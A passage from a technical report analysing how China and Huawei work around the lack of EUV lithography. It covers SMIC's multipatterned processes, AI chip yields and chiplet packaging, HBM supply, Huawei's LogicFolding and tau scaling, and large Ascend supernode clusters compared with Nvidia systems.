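Estimates of the extra lithography are smaller. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese factories need one and a half to two times as many machine-hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. They also say that about a dozen of the 80 or more lithography steps in a 7 nm chip need doubling or quadrupling, which would add 12 to 36 exposures, or 15 to 45%. The machine-hour estimate, which is higher, makes more sense if it covers only immersion machines, since factories can print the less demanding layers on cheaper equipment.

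### From phone chips to AI chips

AI processors use much larger dies than phone processors, and a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. The Kirin 9030, a phone chip, measures about 140 square millimetres. Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, used two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. Many of the dies used in 910Cs reportedly came from TSMC.

In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026), TechInsights argued that N+3 could make phone processors but would not be viable for AI chips in data centres. It expected low yields on such large dies because of the limits of DUV and the newness of the process. It added that China might continue anyway out of national pride, but without commercial success.

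Reported yields for other Chinese AI chips supported this view. According to Tom's Hardware, only about one in five of the AI chips that SMIC made for the Chinese designer Cambricon met their targets, although Cambricon might sell some of the rest as slower products. After Cambricon reported its results for the first nine months of 2025, the market research firm TrendForce considered the older N+2 China's most stable and highest-yielding advanced process.

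Yet Epoch AI reports that SMIC makes the computing dies of Huawei's Ascend 950 AI chip on N+3, and that one version of the chip was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026. The next model, the 960, uses the same process. Huawei also shrank the dies, replacing two of 665 square millimetres with two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks this was probably to improve yield.

TechInsights was therefore too pessimistic about whether SMIC would produce AI dies on N+3, but Huawei's smaller dies suggest that TechInsights had identified the right problem. A die of 400 square millimetres is still almost three times the size of the phone processor. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has published the yield, so the Ascend 950 is good evidence that N+3 can supply AI chips but only weak evidence that it can do so cheaply.

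### How much further SMIC could go

Ahmad and Wagner sketch two possible successors to N+3 that would not need EUV. An N+4 process could return to four fine wires per cell, making the cells about 15% shorter, and could also bring the gates closer together. They estimate its density at 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as TSMC's 5 nm process.

Shorter cells would require finer wiring in other layers. The third wiring layer would have to shrink from 40 nm to about 35 nm, and its k1 under double patterning would drop from 0.28 to 0.245, just below the limit. That layer would then need quadruple patterning too, and the second wiring layer might also need it. Ahmad and Wagner consider each change plausible by itself but expect the combination to be harder than the move from N+2 to N+3.

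An N+5 process could move the power wiring to the back of the wafer, as Intel has done, and reach about 164 million transistors per square millimetre. SMIC would have to thin each wafer, align new patterns on its back and connect them to the transistors from below. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep about twice SMIC's transistor density, because TSMC will also keep improving its processes. Huawei hopes to narrow the gap by stacking layers of logic, which is more a change in packaging than in printing.

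### What the route still imports

Iraq could seek most of the inputs for its calutrons from companies in several countries. China's route around EUV depends much more on one supplier, because ASML also makes the best immersion machines, which are used for multipatterning. Nikon, in Japan, makes immersion machines too, but ASML dominates the market.

Chinese companies stockpiled machines before the restrictions and have kept buying less advanced models. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines worldwide in 2024. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that close to 90 of them went to China, at a total cost of $5 billion to $7 billion. They calculated the number of machines by applying China's 70% share of sales to the worldwide total, not by counting deliveries. Only some of the chipmakers that received the machines make advanced processors.

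Lithography machines already in China still need outside help. Fedasiuk and Torres say immersion machines require specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often carries out on site. Without replacement parts and service, a factory could run its machines for a while, but their alignment and reliability would suffer. In this respect, a stockpile of lithography machines is less secure than a stockpile of finished wafers.

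China also imports photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography. SemiAnalysis wrote in 2023 that a handful of Japanese companies made most of the world's supply, and that all the equipment for applying and developing it was Japanese. Chinese suppliers still had less than 1% of the immersion photoresist market in July 2026, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). Chipmakers use up photoresist continuously. Suppliers often adjust the recipe for a particular customer and layer, so a factory cannot easily switch to another product.

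Huawei has had more success replacing foreign design software. It released several phone chips made on N+2 and N+3 while US rules kept it from using the leading American tools. Manufacturing knowledge is also spreading within China. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, another Chinese chipmaker, on government orders.

### China's own immersion machines

A Chinese immersion machine good enough for multipatterning would remove the biggest of these dependencies. Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned firm founded in 2023, now makes such machines, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The firm has absorbed teams from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's older lithography company, and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei.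 It planned to raise production to about 20 machines in 2027.

DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported the delivery of the first five machines in July and said they were being tested in chip factories. Huawei is helping to organise the effort. Stanciuc relays a Financial Times report that the company invests in lithography suppliers and persuades factories, including SMIC's, to try their machines. Factories need persuading because an untested machine can ruin expensive wafers.

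The "28 nm" label refers to the chips these machines can make without multipatterning. If their lenses have the same NA as ASML's, their resolution is already good enough for N+3. A factory also needs the machines to align layers accurately, work quickly and stay reliable through thousands of wafers. JP Morgan analysts made this point when they played down the effect on ASML. Reuters' source likewise said the Chinese machine was still far from matching ASML's models.

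Forecasters think a machine that meets these demands is years away. James expects the first viable Chinese machine capable of 7 nm in 2038. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected Chinese immersion machines at commercial scale in the mid-2030s. A month later ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presented the first deliveries as discrediting that forecast. Those deliveries were five machines still undergoing tests, which show that China has got past the laboratory stage but do not refute a prediction about commercial scale. Fedasiuk and Torres add that SMIC has already tried out a 28 nm-class immersion machine on 7 nm chips.

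### EUV copies and other ways to print

China is also still trying to copy EUV machines, as Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October 2026 (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026). The most visible recent result is Langdao Silex's light source, which produces 15 watts, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). Commercial machines use about 250 watts or more. A weaker source makes each exposure take longer, so a factory can print fewer wafers per hour.

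Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told Jo that China had also announced a DUV machine a few years earlier. He had not yet heard of anyone using it for mass production. He suspects such announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese EUV machines to make a difference before 2030.

A truly different process would print fine patterns without projecting light through a lens or off mirrors. Electron beams can already do this, but they are too slow for mass production. CSIS notes that they need no mask, so engineers can change a design quickly, and that factories use them to make the masks for other machines.

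Nanoimprint lithography presses a patterned template into a soft resin on the wafer. The template determines how fine the pattern is, so the machine doesn't need short-wavelength light or a large lens. But the template has to touch the wafer, and any dust or damage on it can repeat the same defect many times. Lining up one layer with the next is also difficult. Japan's Canon launched a nanoimprint machine for chipmaking in 2023 and delivered one to a research consortium in Texas in 2024.

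X-rays have shorter wavelengths than EUV light. IBM and others worked on X-ray lithography in the 1980s and 1990s, but they needed masks as fine as the finished pattern and a particle accelerator to supply the X-rays, and the industry chose other methods. Substrate, an American start-up, revived the idea in 2025.

Ahmad and Wagner project that, up to 2031, SMIC and Huawei will use more multipatterning, power wiring on the back of the wafer and stacked logic, and possibly some EUV in the final year. Their projection includes none of the methods described above.

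## Building large processors from smaller dies

A chipmaker that struggles to make large AI dies, as SMIC does, can make smaller ones and join several in one package. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) describes smaller dies and advanced packaging as the way for Chinese designers to get reasonable yields and large volumes. But this method relies more heavily on packaging and memory, which are also scarce in China.

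### The yield calculation

The simplest model of yield assumes that fatal defects fall at random across the wafer:

yield = e^(−defect density × area)

Defect density times area is the average number of defects per die, and the formula gives the chance that a die has none. Suppose a processor needs 800 square millimetres of silicon, which is close to the largest die a lithography machine can print in one exposure. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the yields are:

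- One 800 mm² die: e^(−0.2 × 8) = 20%
- One 400 mm² die: e^(−0.2 × 4) = 45%

The factory has to process about 3,960 square millimetres of silicon for each good large die, but only 1,780 for each good pair of small ones. Splitting the processor cuts the silicon needed by a factor of 2.2. The saving is greater for a chipmaker with a poorer process. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, the yields are 1.8% for the large die and 14% for the small one, and the factor rises to 7.4.

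The factory has to test the dies before joining them. If it paired them untested, the chance that both worked would be 45% × 45%, or 20%, the same as for the large die.

Spare cores make splitting less valuable. An AI processor contains many identical cores, so the maker can switch off a faulty one and still sell the chip. Nvidia's H100 die, for example, has 144 groups of cores, of which at most 132 are active in the products Nvidia sells. The calculation in the table includes this effect, assuming that cores fill three-quarters of the area, that each defect hits a different core, and that the design tolerates two bad cores per 800 square millimetres.

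| | 0.2 defects per cm² | 0.5 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| 800 mm² die, every core must work | 20% | 1.8% |
| 400 mm² die, every core must work | 45% | 14% |
| Silicon saved by splitting | 2.2 times | 7.4 times |
| 800 mm² die, up to two bad cores | 59% | 16% |
| 400 mm² die, up to one bad core | 72% | 34% |
| Silicon saved by splitting | 1.2 times | 2.2 times |

Packaging losses reduce the saving further, because a failed package usually ruins the good dies and memory inside it. A single-die AI processor also has to share a package with its memory, so only the extra failures from joining a second die count against splitting. At 0.2 defects, those failures would have to ruin 55% of packages to cancel the saving if there are no spare cores, or 18% if there are. The circuits that link each small die to its neighbour also take up some of its area.

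SMIC does not publish its defect density, and real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more large dies intact than the formula predicts. The calculation is therefore more useful for explaining why Huawei would want smaller dies than for predicting its output. According to CSET, Huawei gave the earlier Ascend 910B fewer AI cores so that SMIC could make more chips from each wafer.

### How CoWoS joins dies and memory

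In the original form of CoWoS, the finely wired base is an interposer, a piece of silicon that has wires but usually no transistors. TSMC builds the package in four main steps:

1. It makes fine copper wiring on a silicon wafer, along with copper columns that run down into the silicon.
2. It places tested processor dies and HBM stacks on the wafer, connecting them through thousands of tiny solder bumps.
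3. It fills the gaps with resin, grinds down the back of the wafer until the copper columns are exposed, and cuts the wafer into separate units.
4. It mounts each unit on a substrate, a small circuit board with larger contacts that connect to the server.

CoWoS does not need EUV, because the wires on the interposer are much coarser than the finest wires on a processor and older DUV machines can print them. Much of the difficulty is mechanical. Silicon and the substrate expand by different amounts when they heat up, so a large package can warp and crack its joints. An interposer too large for one exposure must also be printed in sections that line up at the edges.

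### The cost of leaving a die

A signal crossing between dies has to pass through extra circuits that send and receive it. UCIe, an industry standard for links between chiplets, set targets of 0.25 to 0.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit across advanced and ordinary packages, and a delay of at most about 2 nanoseconds. The energy per bit is small, but a link between two halves of an AI processor carries a lot of data. At 10 terabytes a second and 0.5 picojoules per bit, the link uses 40 watts.

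Nvidia joins the two dies of its Blackwell processors with a link of that speed, so that software can treat them as one. A slower link uses less power, but programmers then have to divide the work so that the dies seldom need each other's data.

Side-by-side packages also have a geometric limit. He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's chip business, made this a central argument of her first paper on the company's plans, *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (2026). She notes that a square die's computing capacity grows with its area, while memory connections, links and power all enter at its edge. Doubling the die's width quadruples its computing capacity but only doubles the length of its edge.

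Splitting a large die into chiplets barely lengthens its outer edge. A square die of 800 mm² has about 113 mm of edge. Two square dies of 400 mm², placed side by side, have 120 mm of outer edge, because the link between them takes up the facing sides.

### Substitutes for CoWoS

Chinese designers who use chiplets to make up for the loss of EUV need more packaging than their rivals. Because N+3 is only about half as dense as TSMC's N3P, a processor with the same number of transistors needs about twice the silicon, a larger base and more joints.

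Chipmakers can build that base without TSMC in several ways. Fan-out packaging sets the dies in resin and forms copper wiring directly over them, with no silicon interposer. It costs less, but its wires are usually coarser, so fewer connections fit along each edge. Bridge packaging puts a small piece of finely wired silicon only where two dies meet. Intel sells this as EMIB, and TSMC uses bridges in a newer version of CoWoS.

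Panel packaging builds many packages on a rectangular sheet instead of a round wafer. A sheet of 510 by 515 mm has 3.7 times the area of a 300 mm wafer and wastes less space at the edges, but it is harder to keep flat. Panels affect the cost and output of packaging more than the capabilities of each package.

China has a large packaging industry. In January 2023, JCET, its biggest packaging company, announced volume production of a fan-out process for chiplets. Tongfu Microelectronics packages processors for the American company AMD, and SJ Semiconductor, which SMIC and JCET set up together, offers packaging with silicon interposers. He Tingbo's paper lists chiplets, fan-out and established forms of die stacking as the methods for Huawei's Ascend chips until about 2030, and describes them as mature. This is good evidence that Huawei can package its present designs without TSMC, but it doesn't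 show how many packages fail.

Some packaging materials still come from abroad. When Ahmad and Wagner cut open Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip, they found that its substrate used Ajinomoto Build-up Film, an insulating material from the Japanese company Ajinomoto, which meets most of the world's demand for it. An AI processor needs a much larger substrate than a phone chip.

### High-bandwidth memory in China

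HBM is probably harder to replace than CoWoS. Manufacturers make it by grinding ordinary memory dies thinner than a human hair, stacking eight or more, and connecting the layers with copper columns. Each added layer is another chance for the stack to fail. If each layer succeeds 98% of the time, 85% of eight-layer stacks work. At 95% per layer, 66% of eight-layer stacks and 54% of twelve-layer stacks work.

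This memory does not require EUV either. Micron made its HBM3E, a recent generation, without it. China's shortage comes from a lack of experience, suitable equipment and factory capacity. Money and time can do more to overcome these problems than to overcome the lack of optics for an EUV machine.

CXMT, China's largest maker of this kind of memory, is the main domestic candidate to supply the dies. In a teardown of Huawei's top phones, Ahmad and Wagner found CXMT memory in some and Samsung memory in others. CXMT's dies were about as dense as the generation before Samsung's, and Samsung's have been in volume production since 2022. CXMT can therefore make reasonably modern memory dies in quantity. But phone memory does not need the dense vertical connections of HBM, so the teardown is weaker evidence that CXMT can stack dies.

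US rules had already cut China off from foreign HBM by September 2025, when SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT could make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so that would be enough for about 250,000 processors, less than a third of the number of Ascend chips that Huawei reportedly shipped in 2025.

Huawei has responded partly by designing its own memory, as The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports, and partly by using the fastest memory only where it matters most. When a language model processes a prompt, it can handle many words at once, and the processor's arithmetic speed usually limits how fast it runs. When it generates an answer, it produces one word or part of a word at a time and must fetch its parameters again at each step. If a model needs 100 gigabytes of parameters per step, memory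 that delivers 4 terabytes a second allows at most 40 steps a second.

Huawei therefore planned two versions of the Ascend 950. According to its 2025 roadmap, the PR version, for reading prompts and making recommendations, was to have a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second. The DT version, for writing answers and training models, was to have 4 terabytes a second. The PR version lets customers do part of the work with cheaper memory, but training models and generating answers quickly still require memory comparable to HBM.

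### From the Ascend 910C to the 960

The 910C shows how little a second die can achieve without a fast link. Both of its dies are large, so they gave Huawei no yield advantage. According to Huawei, the link between them carries 270 gigabytes a second in each direction, while each die can read its own memory at 1.6 terabytes a second. The link's total of 540 gigabytes a second is about a twentieth of Blackwell's. Huawei's software for running large models assigns work to each die separately, so the 910C behaves more like two processors in one package than one large processor.

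The 950's dies measure about 400 square millimetres, compared with 665 for the 910C's. By the formula, this raises the expected yield from 26% to 45% at 0.2 defects per square centimetre, and from 4% to 14% at 0.5. The package also contains less silicon, about 800 square millimetres instead of 1,330. Huawei could do this partly because N+3 fits more transistors into each square millimetre.

The 960 stays on N+3, so any improvement has to come from its design, packaging, memory or more silicon. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reports that the training version is due in the first quarter of 2027 with 288 gigabytes of memory running at 9.6 terabytes a second, 2.4 times as fast as the 950's. Nvidia's B300, on sale since 2025, has the same memory capacity at 8 terabytes a second, and Nvidia has specified 22 terabytes a second for its next generation, Rubin.

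That date is three quarters earlier than Huawei had planned, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei doubled the promised FP4 speed of the other version, the 960PR. FP4 stores each number in only four bits, so faster FP4 helps most when a model can tolerate such low precision, which is more common in running models than in training them. The Straits Times still places the 960 behind Nvidia's best chips, and Peddie reports that Huawei admits supply cannot keep up. Huawei seems to be improving its designs faster than it can expand production.

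### Huawei's case for tau scaling

In a May 2026 paper, He Tingbo proposed a more ambitious use of packaging. She argues that smaller transistors were only a means to better chips: they switched faster, and signals had less distance to travel. She therefore proposes that engineers measure progress by delay, which she writes as τ (tau), and reduce it wherever they can, from the transistor to the data centre.

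The paper expresses this as a rule in which each generation divides the delay by a factor α:

τ(next) = τ(now) / α

She puts α at about 1.3 a year for phones and up to 10 for AI systems, drawing on Huawei's experience. Since α depends on the application and is based on past products, the rule is more of a target than a law that predicts how fast chips will improve.

Huawei's main technique for phones is LogicFolding, which spreads a circuit over two layers of silicon so that a long wire across the chip becomes a short vertical connection. To join the layers by hybrid bonding, the factory aligns two wafers, presses them together and heats them until the insulating surfaces bond and the copper pads fuse.

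The connections have to be very close together, or signals would need extra wiring to reach them. He Tingbo's later paper, *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (2026), says that some of the most advanced commercial logic chips have connections about 10 micrometres apart. Huawei placed them 1.5 micrometres apart in a phone chip that has about 50 million connections, though only 10 to 15% of them carry signals. It has already made test chips with connections 1 micrometre apart.

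Huawei unveiled that phone chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, on 7 September 2026, and Caixin's *Huawei Unveils First Mass-Produced Logic-Folding Chip in New Tri-Fold Phone* (2026) described it as the company's first mass-produced logic-folding chip. The papers call it the Kirin 2026. By Huawei's measurements, its fastest processor core runs at 3.1 GHz, against 2.75 GHz in the flat Kirin 9030 Pro. The three generations before it had gained only 0.15 GHz in total. On one core, folding shortened the clock wiring by 28% and reduced the number of clock buffers, which boost timing signals, from 43,600 to 19,000.

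Reactions to the theory were mixed. Hutcheson (2026), in *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law*, found "little new here". Ahmad and Wagner note that other companies already use the same approach and call it system-technology co-optimisation, but they also regard LogicFolding as an aggressive form of stacking because it divides a single block of logic between layers. Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, relays a Bloomberg report that the American chip designer Qualcomm will license the patents, which would suggest that the engineering has value outside China.

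### Does a folded chip overheat?

Heat is the most common objection to stacking logic. Two active layers produce heat in the space of one, and heat from one layer has to pass through the other to escape.

He Tingbo's reply is that chips use more energy moving signals than computing with them, so shorter wires reduce the heat at its source. The power a circuit uses as it switches is:

power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × frequency

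Capacitance measures how much charge the wires and transistors need, and longer wires have more of it. Huawei compared the folded and flat chips running at equal performance. The NPU is the part of the chip that runs AI models, and the DSP processes signals such as sound and radio.

| Part of the chip | Change in power | Change in power density |
|---|---|---|
| NPU | −66% | −73% |
| Graphics processor | −58% | Lower |
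| Fastest processor core | −41% | Lower |
| DSP | −25% | +24% |

The DSP produced more heat per square millimetre because folding shrank its footprint by 40% but reduced its power by less. Huawei says its 2027 test chip uses 47% less power than the flat version and has a lower power density.

Shorter wires explain only part of the other savings. In the NPU, Huawei cut the clock frequency by 63% and the voltage from 0.85 to 0.55 volts. By the formula, those two changes alone should reduce power to 0.37 × (0.55/0.85)², or about 15% of the original. Power fell only to 34%, so the new NPU must switch about twice as much capacitance in each cycle. This fits Huawei's description of replacing one large core and two small ones with four large cores. With more cores, Huawei could run each one slowly at a low voltage.

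A flat chip with enough room for the extra cores could use the same method, so the comparison combines the benefit of folding with the benefit of using more silicon. The figures for power and power density also imply that the NPU's footprint grew by about a quarter, even though it now has two layers. He Tingbo acknowledges that lower voltage saved more power than shorter wires did, and that Huawei chose to use the speed it gained to save power. Her first paper describes τ as a law about time rather than energy.

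The objection still largely applies when the chip runs at full speed. The NPU then does 141% more work than its predecessor, the graphics processor 42% more and the fastest core 18% more, but their power densities are higher than in the flat chip. Data centre owners want as much work as possible from expensive processors, so this mode is more relevant to AI chips than the phone's energy-saving one. An AI processor also uses hundreds of watts, compared with a few in a phone.

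Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that the phone chip's upper die does most of the computing, while the lower one holds cache (small, fast memory) and connections to the outside. In the fastest core, for example, most of the computing circuits sit directly above their caches. Cache generally produces less heat than busy logic, so the chip is good evidence that Huawei can manufacture a folded chip but weak evidence that it can solve the harder problem of cooling two layers of busy AI cores.

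### How Huawei counts transistors

Huawei says folding raised transistor density by 55%, from 155 to 238 million per square millimetre. TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper, Highlighting LogicFolding Path* gives the increase as 53.5%, which matches those densities. This discrepancy is a smaller problem than what Huawei counts when it measures density.

Huawei's first paper calculates density as 2 / (gate pitch × cell height). With Ahmad and Wagner's measurements of N+3, the formula gives 154 million, almost exactly Huawei's starting figure. Their own estimate was about 113 million, so Huawei's figures are about 37% higher before any stacking.

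Huawei then divides the number of transistors in both layers by the footprint of one. If it counted the area of both layers, its figure would fall from 238 million to 119 million, less than for the flat chip. Counting only one layer's footprint is reasonable for a phone chip, where space is limited, but it does not mean that a factory gets more transistors from each wafer.

Other companies' stacked chips look much denser than Huawei's by the same measure. Ahmad and Wagner convert Huawei's roadmap to this measure and get 295 million transistors per square millimetre in 2031. AMD's MI450X, an AI processor that stacks two TSMC dies, would reach 460 million in 2026.

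### What folding would do for AI chips

A folded chip uses more silicon, which matters when wafers are scarce. 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) reports that the Kirin 9050 Pro's two dies measure about 121 square millimetres each. Together they use about 70% more silicon than the Kirin 9030. Huawei saves some of its most advanced capacity by making the lower die on the older N+2 process, though N+2 also needs immersion DUV machines.

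Folding can also cancel the yield advantage of chiplets. Huawei bonds whole wafers before cutting them up, so it cannot select the good dies and pair them. At 0.2 defects per cm², a 121 mm² die yields 79%, but both layers work in only 62% of bonded pairs. Two 400 mm² layers would yield 20%, the same as one 800 mm² die. Spare cores and repairable cache would raise these yields. A designer could also fold several small dies and place the stacks side by side.

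He Tingbo's first paper gives a yield of about 100% with "smart redundancy", but lists this figure among the requirements for the bonding process, so it probably refers to the vertical connections and not to finished chips. A commentator quoted by 凤凰网 suspects that the yield of complete packages is still low, because Huawei uses the chip only in its most expensive phones. This is only weak evidence, since companies often reserve new chips for expensive models.

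Export controls may have influenced the choice of bonding method. Techsoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* quotes B.W. Yang of National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan as saying that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan strictly control machines that bond individual dies to a wafer. Machines that bond two whole wafers are easier to get, notably from the Austrian company EV Group, and the Chinese firms Naura and Piotech also make them. He Tingbo gives a different reason, which could also be true: bonding whole wafers allows more accurate alignment.

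Design software is another obstacle. Existing tools treat each die as a separate flat design, while full folding needs software that can place individual cells in either layer. Ahmad and Wagner report that researchers at Peking University have built a prototype design tool for LogicFolding. The two wafers also vary more from each other than dies on the same wafer do, which makes it harder to keep signals synchronized.

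Huawei expects to introduce folding in its AI processors "around 2030", with the Ascend 990, according to the first paper. TrendForce reports the same date from the July revision. Folding could eventually ease the shortage of edge space, because memory bonded to the face of a processor can use its whole area. *M3D-FLOW* (2026), a research design for memory stacked on a processor, cites up to 110,000 connections per square millimetre for this kind of bonding, at 0.3 to 0.88 picojoules per bit. Until Huawei can make such a stack at the size of an AI processor, its Ascend chips will depend on ordinary side-by-side packaging and whatever HBM China can produce.

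## Making up for weaker chips with larger clusters

A developer who can't buy the fastest AI chips can link a larger number of slower ones. Huawei has openly adopted this strategy. In his speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Eric Xu (2025), then the company's rotating chairman, said that mainland China would lag in chipmaking for "a relatively long time". Huawei would therefore get its computing power from very large systems built with the chipmaking processes available to it. These systems link far more chips than Nvidia's do, but China does not make enough chips to fill many of them.

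### What a cluster delivers

A cluster is a group of chips working on the same job. Its useful speed is:

useful speed = number of chips × peak speed of each × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of calculations a chip could do each second if it never had to wait. Utilisation is the share of that speed used for the AI model's own arithmetic. One PFLOPS is 10^15 calculations a second, and one EFLOPS is a thousand times that. Chips run faster on less precise numbers, so a fair comparison between chips has to use the same precision, usually 16-bit or 8-bit (FP8) for training.

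Huawei's Ascend 950 has a peak of 1 PFLOPS at FP8, and Nvidia's new Rubin chip about 17.5. If both ran at 35% utilisation, these two clusters would be equally fast:

- 100,000 Ascend 950s × 1 PFLOPS × 35% = 35 EFLOPS
- 5,700 Rubins × 17.5 PFLOPS × 35% = 35 EFLOPS

In practice, the larger cluster would struggle to reach the same utilisation.

### Why utilisation falls as chips are added

Chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging results. In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on different text. At the end of every step, the groups must combine their results before any can start the next. Adding chips makes the arithmetic faster, but the exchange still takes almost as long.

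Suppose 10,000 chips spend 9 seconds of each step on arithmetic and 1 second on the exchange, so utilisation is at most 90%. If 100,000 chips share the same work, the arithmetic takes 0.9 seconds and the exchange still takes about 1 second. Maximum utilisation falls to 47%, and ten times as many chips complete each step only 5.3 times as fast. Programmers can hide some of the exchange by running it during the arithmetic. They can also process more text in each step, but beyond a certain amount the extra text improves the model less and less.

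Chips also spend more time waiting in a larger cluster, because each step lasts until the slowest chip finishes. If each chip has a 1 in 10,000 chance of running late on a given step, late chips will delay about 10% of steps in a cluster of 1,000 chips and almost every step in a cluster of 100,000.

Hardware failures add to the delay. ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) puts the average time between hardware failures at 300 hours for an Ascend 950 system of about 1,000 chips. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would average one every three hours.

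After a failure, the operators restart from the last saved copy of the model. Suppose they save a copy every 30 minutes, each save takes 2 minutes, and a restart takes 10. Each failure then loses an average of 25 minutes, 10 for the restart and 15 of lost work. At one failure every three hours, restarts and lost work would take up about 14% of the time, and saving another 7%. With 1,000 chips, failures would take up only about 0.1%, and the operators could save less often.

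Huawei's own figures show that the combined losses can be large. In a 100,000-chip cluster built from ordinary eight-chip servers, communication takes up more than 40% of training time, according to *首个采用NPO的昇腾960超节点来了！华为新款AI芯片将提前推出* (黄, 2026). Huawei says its larger building blocks raise utilisation in such a cluster from 20% to 35%, according to a report from the same event, *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (李, 2026).

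That is a 1.75-fold improvement, but 黄 also cites a Huawei simulation in which the improvement was 2.75-fold. If communication takes 40% of the time, eliminating it entirely would make training only 1.67 times as fast. A 1.75-fold improvement is just plausible if communication's true share is a little higher. A 2.75-fold improvement would require communication to take 64% of the time, or large savings elsewhere.

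### Huawei's supernodes

In an ordinary cluster, fast links connect the chips inside each server and a slower network connects the servers. A supernode extends the fast links to hundreds or thousands of chips, so that software can treat them as one machine and each chip can read the others' memory directly. According to Huawei's *AI Full Stack Redefined* (2026), the supernode raises link speed from 100 gigabytes a second to terabytes a second and cuts the round-trip delay from 7 to 3 microseconds.

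The CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, joins 384 Ascend 910C chips in 16 racks. Any chip can send data to any other at full speed, even when all of them are sending at once. Epoch AI puts that speed at 400 gigabytes a second per chip. Nvidia's equivalent links run at 900 gigabytes a second but reach only the 72 chips in one rack. Data leaving an Nvidia rack travels at 100 gigabytes a second.

Linking so many racks was difficult because, as Xu explained, copper cables can connect at most two of them. Optical fibre reaches further but is less reliable, so Huawei designed its optical links to detect a fault and switch to another path within about 100 nanoseconds. By September 2025 it had installed more than 300 of these supernodes. *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (董 and 白, 2026) reports that the number had passed 1,000 a year later. That would be about 384,000 chips if all the supernodes were full size.

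Huawei's later supernodes are smaller than it first announced. Xu promised an Atlas 950 system with 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets by the end of 2026, and an Atlas 960 with 15,488 chips a year later. The Atlas 950 that Huawei presented in July 2026 had 1,024 chips (Zhang, Li and Zheng, 2026, *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC*). The 960 supernode, which Huawei launched in September for delivery in 2027, has up to 4,096 chips.

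The design of the network may explain the smaller Atlas 950. Epoch AI describes the 8,192-chip version as eight groups of 1,024 chips joined by another layer of switches. At that size Huawei cannot connect every pair of chips at full speed, and data travelling between distant chips may be delayed in shared parts of the network. Huawei can still join several groups, and still advertises the larger size, but programmers then have to keep most communication within each group.

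The 960 supernode moves the components that turn electrical signals into light to within a few centimetres of each processor, which saves power and avoids long copper connections. DoNews' *华为发布全球首个采用NPO的超节点* reports that 5,500 of these components replace 48,000 conventional optical modules, and that the system runs twice as long between failures. Huawei also claims 99.8% availability. A 100,000-chip cluster would need about 25 supernodes, and if they failed independently, all 25 would be available about 95% of the time.

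### Compared with Nvidia's systems

The table compares each generation with the Nvidia rack of the same period. The figures come mainly from the two companies' specifications, and some system totals are calculated from the figures for each chip.

| System | Year | Chips | Peak speed | High-speed memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 2025 | 384 | 0.3 EFLOPS, 16-bit | 49 TB |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 2025 | 72 | 0.18 EFLOPS, 16-bit | 13 TB |
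| Huawei Atlas 950, as presented | 2026 | 1,024 | 1 EFLOPS, FP8 | Up to 144 TB |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 2026 | 72 | 1.26 EFLOPS, FP8 | 20.7 TB |
| Huawei Ascend 960 supernode | 2027 | 4,096 | 8 EFLOPS, FP8 | About 1,000 TB |

In 2025 Huawei's supernode had about five times as many chips as Nvidia's rack and was faster. The 2026 supernode has 14 times as many chips as Nvidia's rack and is about a fifth slower. Xu had said that the Atlas 950 would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's system and 56.8 times as many chips, but he was describing the 8,192-chip version. His chip ratio used the number in Nvidia's original name for the Rubin rack, NVL144, which was based on counting each of the two dies in a package as a chip. An Ascend 950 also has two dies, so the ratio is 114 when each package is counted as one chip for both companies.

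Huawei compares better on memory. An Atlas 950 supernode can hold about seven times as much data in fast memory as a Rubin rack. This helps with very large models, especially those that spread their parameters over many chips and use only some of the parameters for each word. But a customer can also buy several Nvidia racks. The 960 supernode will be about as fast as six and a half Rubin racks, which together contain fewer than 500 chips.

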